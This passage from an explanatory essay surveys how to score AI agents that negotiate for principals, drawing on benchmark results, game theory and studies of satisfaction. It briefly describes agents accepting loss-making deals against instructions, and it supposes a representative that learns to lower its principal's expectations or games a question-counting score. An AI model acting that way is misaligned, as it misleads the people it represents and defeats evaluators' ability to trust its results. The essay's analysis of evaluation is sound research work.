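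In the mirror-play talks, the models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay. Of the 4.6 percentage points they missed, 2.9 came from poor terms in otherwise sensible deals, 1.1 from failed talks and 0.6 from loss-making contracts. The models took an average of 2.98 rounds and lost another 21 to 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors.

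One reason for the delay was that sellers who opened the talks proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the average of the two possible demands. In equilibrium, the seller's first offer would suit a buyer with high demand, and the buyer's response would show whether demand was high. Buyers who opened did better, proposing 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low.

The loss from delay is much less certain than the other losses because it exists only in the formula in the prompt, and Liang and Xu call the discounted results a stress test. Still, discounting for delay has a large effect on rankings. Qwen3-Max took the most rounds of any model, and the discount lowers its score from 98.7% to 50.8%, below all three models in the weakest group.

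The prompts also told agents to refuse any contract with a negative expected profit. Liang and Xu sorted the models into three groups, and one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of talks in the weakest group, 0.6% in the middle group and 0.0% among the flagships. In the weakest group, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason before answering, had rates of 36.2% and 20.0%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can reason, had a rate of only 2.9%. In cross-play, however, 3 of the flagships' 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

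Loss-making contracts are easier to attribute than most results. Whatever the counterpart did, the agent could have refused.

### Does capability only create value?

Liang and Xu sum up one of their findings as "capability creates value, patience divides it". They asked how much of the variation in the mirror-play deals each part of the design could explain, leaving out the loss-making ones:

| | Part of explained variation in value created | Part of explained variation in buyer's share |
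|---|---|---|
| Model's capability group | 66% | 8% |
| Patience stated in the prompt | 7% | 90% |
| Buyer's demand | 27% | 2% |
| Who proposes first | 0% | 0% |

These are percentages of the explained variation only. The four factors together explain about 7% of the total variation in value created and 15% of that in the buyer's share. Most of the variation between individual talks therefore came from something else, including chance and differences between models in the same group. The calculation also leaves out the provider, although the buyer's share differed by 30 percentage points between OpenAI's and Alibaba's models.

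A more serious problem is that in mirror-play, a more capable buyer always faces an equally capable seller, so capability can have little effect on the division. Patience often differed between the two sides, so its large effect is unsurprising. The result therefore can't rule out that a better model would win its principal a larger share.

Another 480 talks, which paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, suggest that the buyer's share depends on which model takes which side. The buyer's share was 35.2% when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini and 52.3% when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2. As the seller, GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini, and held out almost half a round longer. The mixed pairs created about as much value as pairs of the same model, so in this case capability mainly affected how the value was divided.

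*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or set a public budget. It reports that more capable agents raised joint efficiency and also extracted more from weaker agents. A counterpart could therefore end up worse off after a principal upgrades its representative, even if the deal's total value rises.

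The result also depends partly on the principal's instructions. A principal can tell its agent to act more or less patient than the principal really is. Liang and Xu tested three settings and calculated profit using the principal's true discount factor. When that factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers when the prompt understated their patience. All nine did best as sellers with the true figure. Choosing the best setting separately for each model and situation would have added about $75 to the average buyer's profit and $18 to the average seller's. Those gains are probably overestimates, because Liang and Xu picked the best settings after seeing the results. Still, a tester who compares two models should give both the same patience setting, or an effect of the prompt may be mistaken for a difference between the models.

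The providers ranked in the same order when Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts and when they restricted the agents to numerical offers, so the differences between providers did not depend entirely on patience or conversation. Language helped a little. Without it, the deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the captured surplus fell from 95.4% to 92.8%.

### Why equilibrium play can be a poor reply

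An equilibrium is a useful standard for the joint result, but a representative shouldn't necessarily follow it. When the seller was patient and the buyer was not, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13% of the surplus, but AI buyers got 40.2%. A buyer's representative that settled for 13% would have matched the equilibrium while giving up 27 percentage points that sellers were willing to concede. With the patience reversed, the buyer's equilibrium share was 91%, but AI buyers got only 70.9%. The shortfall could reflect weak buyers or sellers who refused such a small share, and comparing the result with the equilibrium doesn't show which.

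Each new task also needs its own solution. The theory Liang and Xu used covered private information only when the seller makes the first offer, so they had to derive the other case themselves. Even the small machine parts purchase would be difficult to solve if neither firm knew the other's 11 point values. A negotiation in which the parties can invent new terms has no fixed set of moves to analyze.

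### Counterparts with known rules

To find the best reply to a particular counterpart, the scorer needs to know how that counterpart would have answered other offers. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by using a computer program as the counterpart. The agents negotiate only over price. For each negotiation, the program draws a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and an aggressive, neutral or conciliatory attitude. Fixed formulas, with some random variation, then determine whether it accepts, walks away or makes another offer.

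For example, a selling program lowers its price by a fraction of the distance between its last offer and its limit. Urgency and a conciliatory attitude make the fraction larger, and an aggressive attitude makes it smaller. A language model turns the program's decision into a message but can't change the decision. Every tested agent meets the same 1,800 counterparts, including 600 for which no acceptable price exists. The random draws are also the same, so differences in the results come from the agents.

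The scorer has the formulas, so it can work backward from the last round to calculate a nearly ideal strategy against the program. The table compares some of the 13 models with that strategy in the talks where an acceptable price existed. The last row shows a simple rule that moves 30% of the way to its own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Deal rate | Share of available surplus | Result relative to calculated strategy |
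|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 67% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 22% |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 39% | 43% |

Claude Opus 4.6 left 31% of the surplus to its counterparts or lost it in failed talks. It fell short of the calculated strategy by only 24%, because even a nearly ideal negotiator couldn't have obtained everything. This comparison is fairer than counting every conceded point as a mistake. It also shows differences that don't appear in deal rates. For example, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate of any model but a much smaller share than Claude.

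Zhang and colleagues then investigated why agents fell short by repeating the same talks with more information. In one version, the agent received the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the counterpart's hidden characteristics. In another, it learned the characteristics themselves. The improvements divide the shortfall into three parts:

```
inference   = result with exact probabilities − ordinary result
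uncertainty = result with full knowledge − result with exact probabilities
control     = result of calculated strategy − result with full knowledge
```

GPT-4o-mini's problem was control, since 98% of its shortfall remained even when it was given the counterpart's price limit, urgency and attitude. For Grok 4.20, 82% of the shortfall came from uncertainty and 18% from inference. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities barely improved its results, but with full information it beat the calculated strategy, which is possible because the calculation uses discrete steps. A developer should therefore train GPT-4o-mini to use the information it has and Claude Opus 4.7 to bargain under uncertainty.

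Better information could even hurt the models' results. All 13 got a smaller share from versions of the program whose messages gave honest hints about its attitude than from versions whose messages were uninformative. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and for four models it could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made their play erratic.

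A price-only test can't measure value creation, but the method could work for several issues. A simulated supplier could have a hidden point value for each delivery and payment date and a rule for when it reveals them. The scorer could then calculate how much joint surplus a good sequence of questions and offers would have produced with a closed supplier, and would not penalize a representative for missing the full 80 points.

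A best reply is only as realistic as the counterpart it answers. The program decides whether to accept an offer using a formula based on the price, its own urgency, the time left and how the agent has conceded. The formula leaves out friendliness, which was associated with more deals in the MIT competition, so a representative would get no credit for being friendly. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with Amazon prices for 831 products. The ranking of 11 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.90, but the counterpart used the same formulas, so this shows only that the ranking doesn't depend much on the prices.

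AI negotiators compared less favorably with simple rules in another simulator, *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026). AI sellers negotiated the price of customized vehicles with simulated buyers, whose valuations and patience were hidden. The sellers reached a deal more than 99% of the time, but the best model made only slightly more profit than random play and far less than a simple concession rule. In TERMS-Bench, by contrast, every model except GPT-4o-mini beat all three simple concession rules. The two studies gave their agents different tasks and information, so their results don't contradict each other, but a claim that AI negotiators beat simple rules needs support from more than one simulator.

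### Rankings that depend on the other agents

Real principals face a changing mix of counterparts, and the mix can decide which representative is best. Suppose the buyer and the supplier each choose between two kinds of agent. A firm agent demands a surplus of 60 and refuses anything less. A flexible agent proposes the even trade but accepts 20 if the other side insists. The surpluses (buyer/supplier) are:

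| | Firm supplier agent | Flexible supplier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buyer agent | 0/0 | 60/20 |
| Flexible buyer agent | 20/60 | 40/40 |

If a quarter of suppliers use firm agents, a firm buyer agent averages 45 points and a flexible one 35. If three quarters of suppliers use them, the firm buyer agent averages 15 and the flexible one 25. A cross-play tournament would therefore rank the firm agent above or below the flexible one depending on which other agents the organizers invited. Mirror-play, which pairs each agent with a copy of itself, would give the firm agent 0 and the flexible one 40, even though the firm agent is the better choice when most suppliers use flexible agents.

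Meta-game analysis treats the choice of an agent as a move in a game between principals. The analyst first runs every pairing to fill in a table like the one above, then looks for an equilibrium, a mix of agents in which no principal would gain by switching agents. In the example, one equilibrium has equal numbers of firm and flexible agents on both sides, and every principal averages 30 points. An agent's regret is the amount its principal could gain by switching while the others stay the same. If everyone used flexible agents, the joint surplus would be 80 in every negotiation, but each principal would have a regret of 20, because it would get 60 instead of 40 with a firm agent. As principals switched, the average joint surplus could fall to 60.

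Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, applied this method to nine versions of language models, along with agents trained by trial and error and agents that followed simple fixed rules. The agents bargained over how to divide a set of items that each agent valued differently. In equilibrium, the OpenAI models o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total value and fairness, and they were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that a crude opponent revealed faults that more accommodating opponents might not have.

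An equilibrium isn't always a clear guide. The example has two other equilibria, one in which all buyers use firm agents and all suppliers use flexible ones, and one in which the roles are reversed. The firm agent is the right choice for a buyer in the first but the wrong one in the second. Adding one new agent to the table can also change the equilibria, so the analyst may have to repeat the whole calculation after a model release.

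A buyer that knows which agents its suppliers use can calculate each representative's average score from the table. If 80% of the suppliers have firm agents, a firm representative would average 12 points and a flexible one 24. The buyer should choose the flexible representative, at least until its suppliers change their agents.

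## Scoring when preferences are uncertain, and what the transcript adds

All the scores so far rely on the purchase's payoff table, which values fast delivery at exactly 40 points for the buyer. A test designer can choose such numbers, but a real company rarely has them. It may have told its representative only that delivery is important, and its factory and accounts department might disagree about how important.

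Clyman and Tripp (2000), in *Discrepant Values and Measures of Negotiator Performance*, argue that performance is hard to measure correctly because negotiators may be maximizing something other than what the scorer assumes. They call this mismatch discrepant values. A score that ignores it can make good performance look poor, or the reverse.

Suppose a scorer uses the original table, but fast delivery is really worth only 15 points to the buyer, middle delivery 7.5 and slow delivery nothing. The even trade then gives the buyer a surplus of 15 instead of 40, and the hard bargain gives it 22.5 instead of 35. The scorer would rank the even trade 5 points above the hard bargain when it is really 7.5 points below. The giveaway, which the scorer would credit with a surplus of 20, would leave the buyer 5 points worse off than no deal. (These figures assume that the buyer's other supplier would deliver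 slowly, so the reservation value stays at 20.)

The joint surplus is less sensitive to this mistake. It is now 55 for the even trade and 37.5 for the hard bargain, so the even trade still creates more value. But of the 17.5 points the even trade gains over the compromise, the supplier gets 15 and the buyer only 2.5.

Clyman and Tripp note that discrepant values can lead researchers into both Type I errors (finding a difference that doesn't exist) and Type II errors (missing one that does). If fast delivery is worth 30 points to the buyer, the even trade and the hard bargain are equally good, but a scorer who assumes 40 will report a difference of 5. If the scorer assumes 30 and the true value is 15, the two deals will seem equal although the hard bargain is better. Running more test negotiations doesn't correct either error.

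### Whose values count

Clyman and Tripp were writing about people in experiments. A student may accept fewer points to treat the other side fairly, and a researcher who counts only points will mistake this for weak bargaining.

The argument applies differently to a representative, because the values that matter are its principal's. Values that differ from the payoff table excuse a low score only if the principal holds them. A model that concedes on price because its training made it agreeable is also pursuing something other than the payoffs in the table, but that doesn't make the deal any better for a buyer who wanted a low price.

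It helps to score a representative twice, once against the preferences the principal stated and once against the principal's real preferences. Suppose the buyer said that fast delivery was worth 40 points when it was worth 15, and the representative chose the even trade over the hard bargain. That choice scores well on the first measure but badly on the second, because the representative negotiated soundly from a wrong briefing. If the representative had conducted the briefing itself, as AI agents increasingly can, it would share responsibility for the second score.

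### Asking the principal about trade-offs

The obvious remedy is to ask the principal before the talks, preferably about a specific exchange. A rating of how important delivery is from 1 to 10 tells the representative less, because a buyer could answer 9 for both delivery and price without saying how much of one it would give up for the other. Compared with the hard bargain, the even trade gives the buyer fast delivery instead of middle delivery, but 10 fewer points on price and 5 fewer on payment. So the representative could ask, "Would you give up $15,000 to get the parts on the fast date instead of the middle one?" A yes means that the buyer prefers the even trade.

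The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal had to work from much rougher information. Claude's interviews with the participants lasted less than ten minutes. The agents then traded without consulting anyone, though Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use them this way in the real world. One participant ended up buying a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Claude had guessed his taste very well, but a second identical snowboard is usually worth much less than the first. A payoff table that adds up separate values for each item can't represent this. The purchase's table has the same problem if, say, fast delivery is useful only when the buyer has the cash to start production. An interview should therefore cover combinations of terms as well as individual ones.

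The prices people state may also be bargaining positions. Participants who asked for aggressive negotiating gave asking prices about $26 higher on average than the others. They may have valued their belongings more, or they may have been starting high. If a seller who starts high also overstates the lowest price they would accept, and the scorer uses that price as the reservation value, the scorer will underestimate the seller's surplus.

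### Scoring over a range

Even a careful interview may produce only a range. Suppose the buyer can say that fast delivery is worth somewhere between $15,000 and $40,000 more than slow delivery, with middle delivery worth half as much. With w for the value of fast delivery in points, the buyer's surpluses are:

| Deal | Buyer's surplus | w = 15 | w = 30 | w = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm trade | 20 + w | 35 | 50 | 60 |
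| Price sweep | 25 + w/2 | 32.5 | 40 | 45 |
| Even trade | w | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| Hard bargain | 15 + w/2 | 22.5 | 30 | 35 |
| Compromise | 5 + w/2 | 12.5 | 20 | 25 |
| Giveaway | w − 20 | −5 | 10 | 20 |

These six deals form 15 pairs, and in 14 of them the same deal wins over the whole range. For example, the firm trade is always best and the giveaway is always worst. Only the even trade and the hard bargain change places, when w passes 30. The scorer can report the other 14 comparisons with confidence and say that this one depends on the buyer.

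Averaging the surpluses in the last comparison requires an assumption about how likely each value between 15 and 40 is. If all are equally likely, the hard bargain has an average surplus of 28.75 and the even trade 27.5, a lead of 1.25 points. The buyer has given no evidence that they are equally likely, so asking the buyer one more question would be more useful than averaging.

Fewer comparisons hold when several values are uncertain. Suppose late payment could be worth anything from 5 to 20 points to the buyer instead of exactly 10, with middle payment again worth half. If the buyer values late payment at 20 and fast delivery at 15, it loses 10 points by exchanging middle payment for prompt payment and gains only 7.5 from the faster delivery. The price sweep then beats the firm trade, and the compromise beats the even trade. Twelve of the 15 comparisons still hold over both ranges.

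The scorer should set the ranges before seeing the results, since a scorer who has seen them could easily widen or narrow the ranges until a favored representative wins. Reservation values also need a range if the scorer compares deals with impasses. They don't affect a comparison of two deals for the same buyer, because the scorer subtracts the same number from both.

### What satisfaction can measure

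Another way to avoid the payoff table is to ask people how satisfied they are. *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) introduces a questionnaire for this, the Subjective Value Inventory, and defines subjective value as the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation.

They first asked 103 students, members of the public and negotiation practitioners to list everything that had mattered to them in two recent negotiations. Half listed nothing about the objective terms of the agreement. Those who did list such terms rated them no more important, on average, than the other things they cared about. This may be partly because the survey defined negotiation as any situation in which someone has to communicate with another person to achieve a goal, and many of those situations probably had no price to discuss.

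Fifteen negotiation experts then sorted examples of the answers into groups, which led to the four parts of the questionnaire. Each part has four questions:

- feelings about the terms, such as whether the negotiator got a good result
- feelings about oneself, such as having saved face or done the right thing
- feelings about the process, such as whether the other side listened
- feelings about the relationship, such as trust in the other side

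Curhan and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 104 business students, who negotiated a multi-issue deal over recycling equipment. The points a student earned were imperfectly related to feelings about the terms and unrelated to the other three parts of the questionnaire. Later in the course, the students rated their earlier counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted toward their grades. Students who had reported higher subjective value were more eager to work with the same person again, while the points they had earned made no significant difference. If a buyer will need the same supplier next year, the supplier's answers could therefore add useful information to the payoff table.

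When an AI negotiates, it is less clear who should fill in the questionnaire. A principal who wasn't present can judge the terms but has little basis for saying whether the other side listened. A human counterpart can answer all four parts. An AI counterpart can also produce answers, as in the MIT competition's ratings, but they don't show how the company it represents will feel about the deal.

Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for surplus. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators with higher aspirations got better results but were less satisfied with them. *Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation* distinguishes behavior that improves both objective and subjective value from behavior that improves one at the other's expense. A representative trained to maximize its principal's satisfaction might learn to lower the principal's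 expectations before the talks. A buyer who had been told to expect a surplus of 15 could be happier with the compromise than a better-informed buyer would be with the even trade.

### Worse prices that people didn't seem to notice

Project Deal allowed a direct comparison between satisfaction and prices. In December 2025, Anthropic ran four versions of the same market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. The participants didn't know about this difference when they answered a survey about their agents' deals.

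Opus agents got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per participant.

The survey showed much smaller differences:

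| Survey measure | Opus | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Average fairness rating (1 and 7 unfair to one side, 4 balanced) | 4.05 | 4.06 |
| Participants with both models who preferred that model's results | 17 | 11 |

Participants were also slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They had an unusually good chance to notice, since the survey showed them the results of all four markets, while a real principal would see only one. But the survey is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. Only 28 people had used both models, and at least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so many could have noticed without producing a significant result. An average fairness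 rating near 4 could also come from deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions.

These were mainly price bargains over single items, so the price gaps mostly concern value claiming. The extra deals may have created value by getting more items to people who wanted them. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice if an agent missed a trade between delivery and payment. A missed trade might be even harder to notice, because a buyer who got the compromise would see a reasonable price and delivery date, and nothing to suggest that each firm could have scored 15 points more.

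### The negotiator's dilemma

A scorer can find such a missed trade in a transcript if they can interpret the moves in it. Interpreting them is hard because of what Lax and Sebenius call the negotiator's dilemma. To find the trade in the purchase, at least one firm has to reveal something about its priorities, but the other firm can use that information to claim more for itself.

Suppose the buyer's representative says that it badly needs fast delivery and cares little about the payment date. An open supplier replies that fast delivery costs it little and that it would love prompt payment, and they agree on the even trade. A guarded supplier pretends that fast delivery would be very expensive, and demands prompt payment and the highest price in return. Believing this, the buyer accepts the giveaway. If both sides are guarded, neither discovers what the other wants, and they settle for the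 compromise. The surpluses (buyer/supplier) are:

| | Open supplier | Guarded supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Open buyer | 40/40 | 20/60 |
| Guarded buyer | 60/20 | 25/25 |

The buyer does better by being guarded whatever the supplier does. It gets 60 instead of 40 from an open supplier, and 25 instead of 20 from a guarded one. The same is true for the supplier. But if both are guarded, each gets 25, whereas each would get 40 if both were open. A short essay, *What Does it Mean to Create or Claim Value?* (2003), compares the negotiator's dilemma to the prisoner's dilemma for this reason, and with these numbers the two have the same structure.

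Real negotiators can reveal their preferences gradually, instead of choosing once between complete openness and none as in the table. A representative can say that delivery matters more to it than payment, without saying how much more, and wait for the supplier to reveal something similar. If the supplier refuses, the representative can stop. This resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Curhan and colleagues note that tit-for-tat succeeds in the long run by keeping cooperation stable, although it never outperforms the player it is facing. Tit-for-tat protects a representative less well in a single negotiation, where the supplier may be able to exploit one revealing message.

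In *Integrative Negotiation*, Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024) model negotiation in two stages. The parties first share their priorities and look for more surplus, then bargain. They find that the two stages still interact in complex ways. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* predicts that experienced negotiators will do better than naive ones at competitive tasks, especially when they know the other side's preferences and the incentives are high. A representative that answers every question fully may therefore do well against a weak counterpart but badly against a skilled one.

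### Why one move can have two labels

Counting the creating and claiming moves in a transcript doesn't work well as a way to score a representative on each. When a buyer's representative writes "We need the parts quickly and could pay promptly in return", it proposes the trade that creates value, but it also asks for the delivery date that the buyer wants most. Whether the message helps or hurts the buyer depends on how the supplier responds.

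Olekalns and Smith (2003), in *Social Motives in Negotiation*, found a similar ambiguity in a simulated employment negotiation. They compared pairs in which both people cared mainly about their own results, pairs in which both also cared about the other's, and mixed pairs. In every kind of pair, those with high joint gains shared more information about priorities and were less contentious. But when at least one person was self-interested, the sequences of moves associated with high joint gains served to divide resources. A scorer who marked those sequences down as claiming would have penalized the pairs that created the most value.

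Offers can also mislead. The buyer's representative could pretend that late payment is vital and then "concede" it in return for a lower price. Bac (2001), in *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations*, models talks in which parties can make misleading offers to claim value instead of creating it, which may lead to an impasse in the early rounds. So a representative that rejects a promising early offer isn't necessarily missing a trade, because it may have good reason to doubt the offer.

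A scorer who knows what the principal told its representative can check whether a claim about priorities was true, which the counterpart cannot do. If both negotiators are AI agents, the scorer can also test the effect of a disclosure by restarting the talks many times from just before that message, with and without it, and comparing the results. If the buyer averages 38 points with the disclosure and 27 without it, the disclosure helped the buyer against that counterpart, regardless of how it was labeled.

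### Questions, packages and missed trades

Transcripts are most useful for explaining a result that the payoff table already shows to be poor. Suppose two representatives both end up with the compromise. In the first transcript, the supplier mentions that it is short of cash this quarter, and the representative replies with another demand about price. In the second, the representative looks for a trade by asking twice which terms matter most to the supplier, but the supplier refuses to say. Both representatives get the same score, but only the first clearly needs to change how it negotiates, because it missed a trade that the supplier had almost proposed.

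A scorer can also check whether the representative discussed the issues one at a time or proposed packages. One technique is to make several package offers at once, all equally good for the side that proposes them. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, on its *value creation* page, describes these "multiple equivalent simultaneous offers" as a way of both creating and claiming value. In the original purchase, the buyer's representative could offer three deals that each give the buyer a surplus of 40:

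| Offer | Price (buyer/supplier) | Delivery | Payment | Supplier's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20/20 | fast | prompt | 40 |
| B | 40/0 | middle | prompt | 25 |
| C | 10/30 | fast | late | 10 |

A supplier that prefers A to C will accept a price one step worse to get prompt payment instead of late payment. If it also prefers A to B, it would rather deliver fast than lose two steps on price. The buyer learns this without asking a direct question. The offers also reveal information about the buyer. If the supplier guesses that all three offers are equally good for the buyer, it can work out from A and B that fast delivery is worth 20 points more to the buyer than middle delivery.

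The score should depend on whether a representative's next offer uses what it has learned, not on how many questions it asks or package offers it makes. If each question earned points, a representative trained on the score could ask about priorities ten times and ignore the answers.

### Similar surplus from different conduct

The study by Qian and colleagues, discussed earlier for its frequently rejected Bayesian agents, shows how much an evaluator can miss by looking only at the result. Three players each start with ten chips of two, three or four colors. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other color. A player who values blue chips at 20 cents can sell them for green ones to a player who values them at 90 cents, and both gain. The players take turns proposing exchanges, three each, and the other two accept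 or decline.

Qian and colleagues had 216 people play 144 games in groups of three, then repeated the same games with groups of AI agents. In the three-color version, people and OpenAI's GPT-4o had similar average gains, at 59% and 62% of the largest possible total.

People and GPT-4o made quite different proposals. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, which looks fair but ignores what the chips are worth. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, so its proposals brought it little surplus and sometimes a loss. The other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. Since every group contained only one kind of player, the generous proposals went to equally generous partners. Against a player that kept asking for more, the same habit could lose GPT-4o's principal a lot, and the 62% does not reflect that risk.

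To find missed opportunities, Qian and colleagues also compared trades with those that became available later. They use "forced regret" for cases where an earlier trade prevents a player from taking a better one, and "unforced regret" for cases where the player could have taken the better trade but didn't. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by giving up nine of its ten red chips on the first turn. On the second turn, it was offered a trade worth $2.00 that required all ten. GPT-4o's agents had high rates of forced regret because they committed their chips early.

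This hindsight is useful for finding patterns, but it is a harsh way to judge a single decision. The player who took the $1.80 couldn't have known that a better offer was coming, and waiting would have risked a sure gain for an extra 20 cents. It would be fairer to judge whether waiting looked worthwhile given what the player knew at the time, although the scorer would then have to estimate what the others were likely to offer.

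GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the players exchanged proposals without any conversation, so the study is weak evidence about how current models negotiate in words. Qian and colleagues also make a recommendation that doesn't depend on those models, which is to evaluate an agent's conduct as well as its results and check whether its strategy matches the intentions and risk tolerance of the person it represents. Two representatives could both average a surplus of 38 for their buyers, one by almost always getting the even trade and the other by gambling on the firm trade and often failing. A buyer whose factory will stop without the parts should prefer the first.
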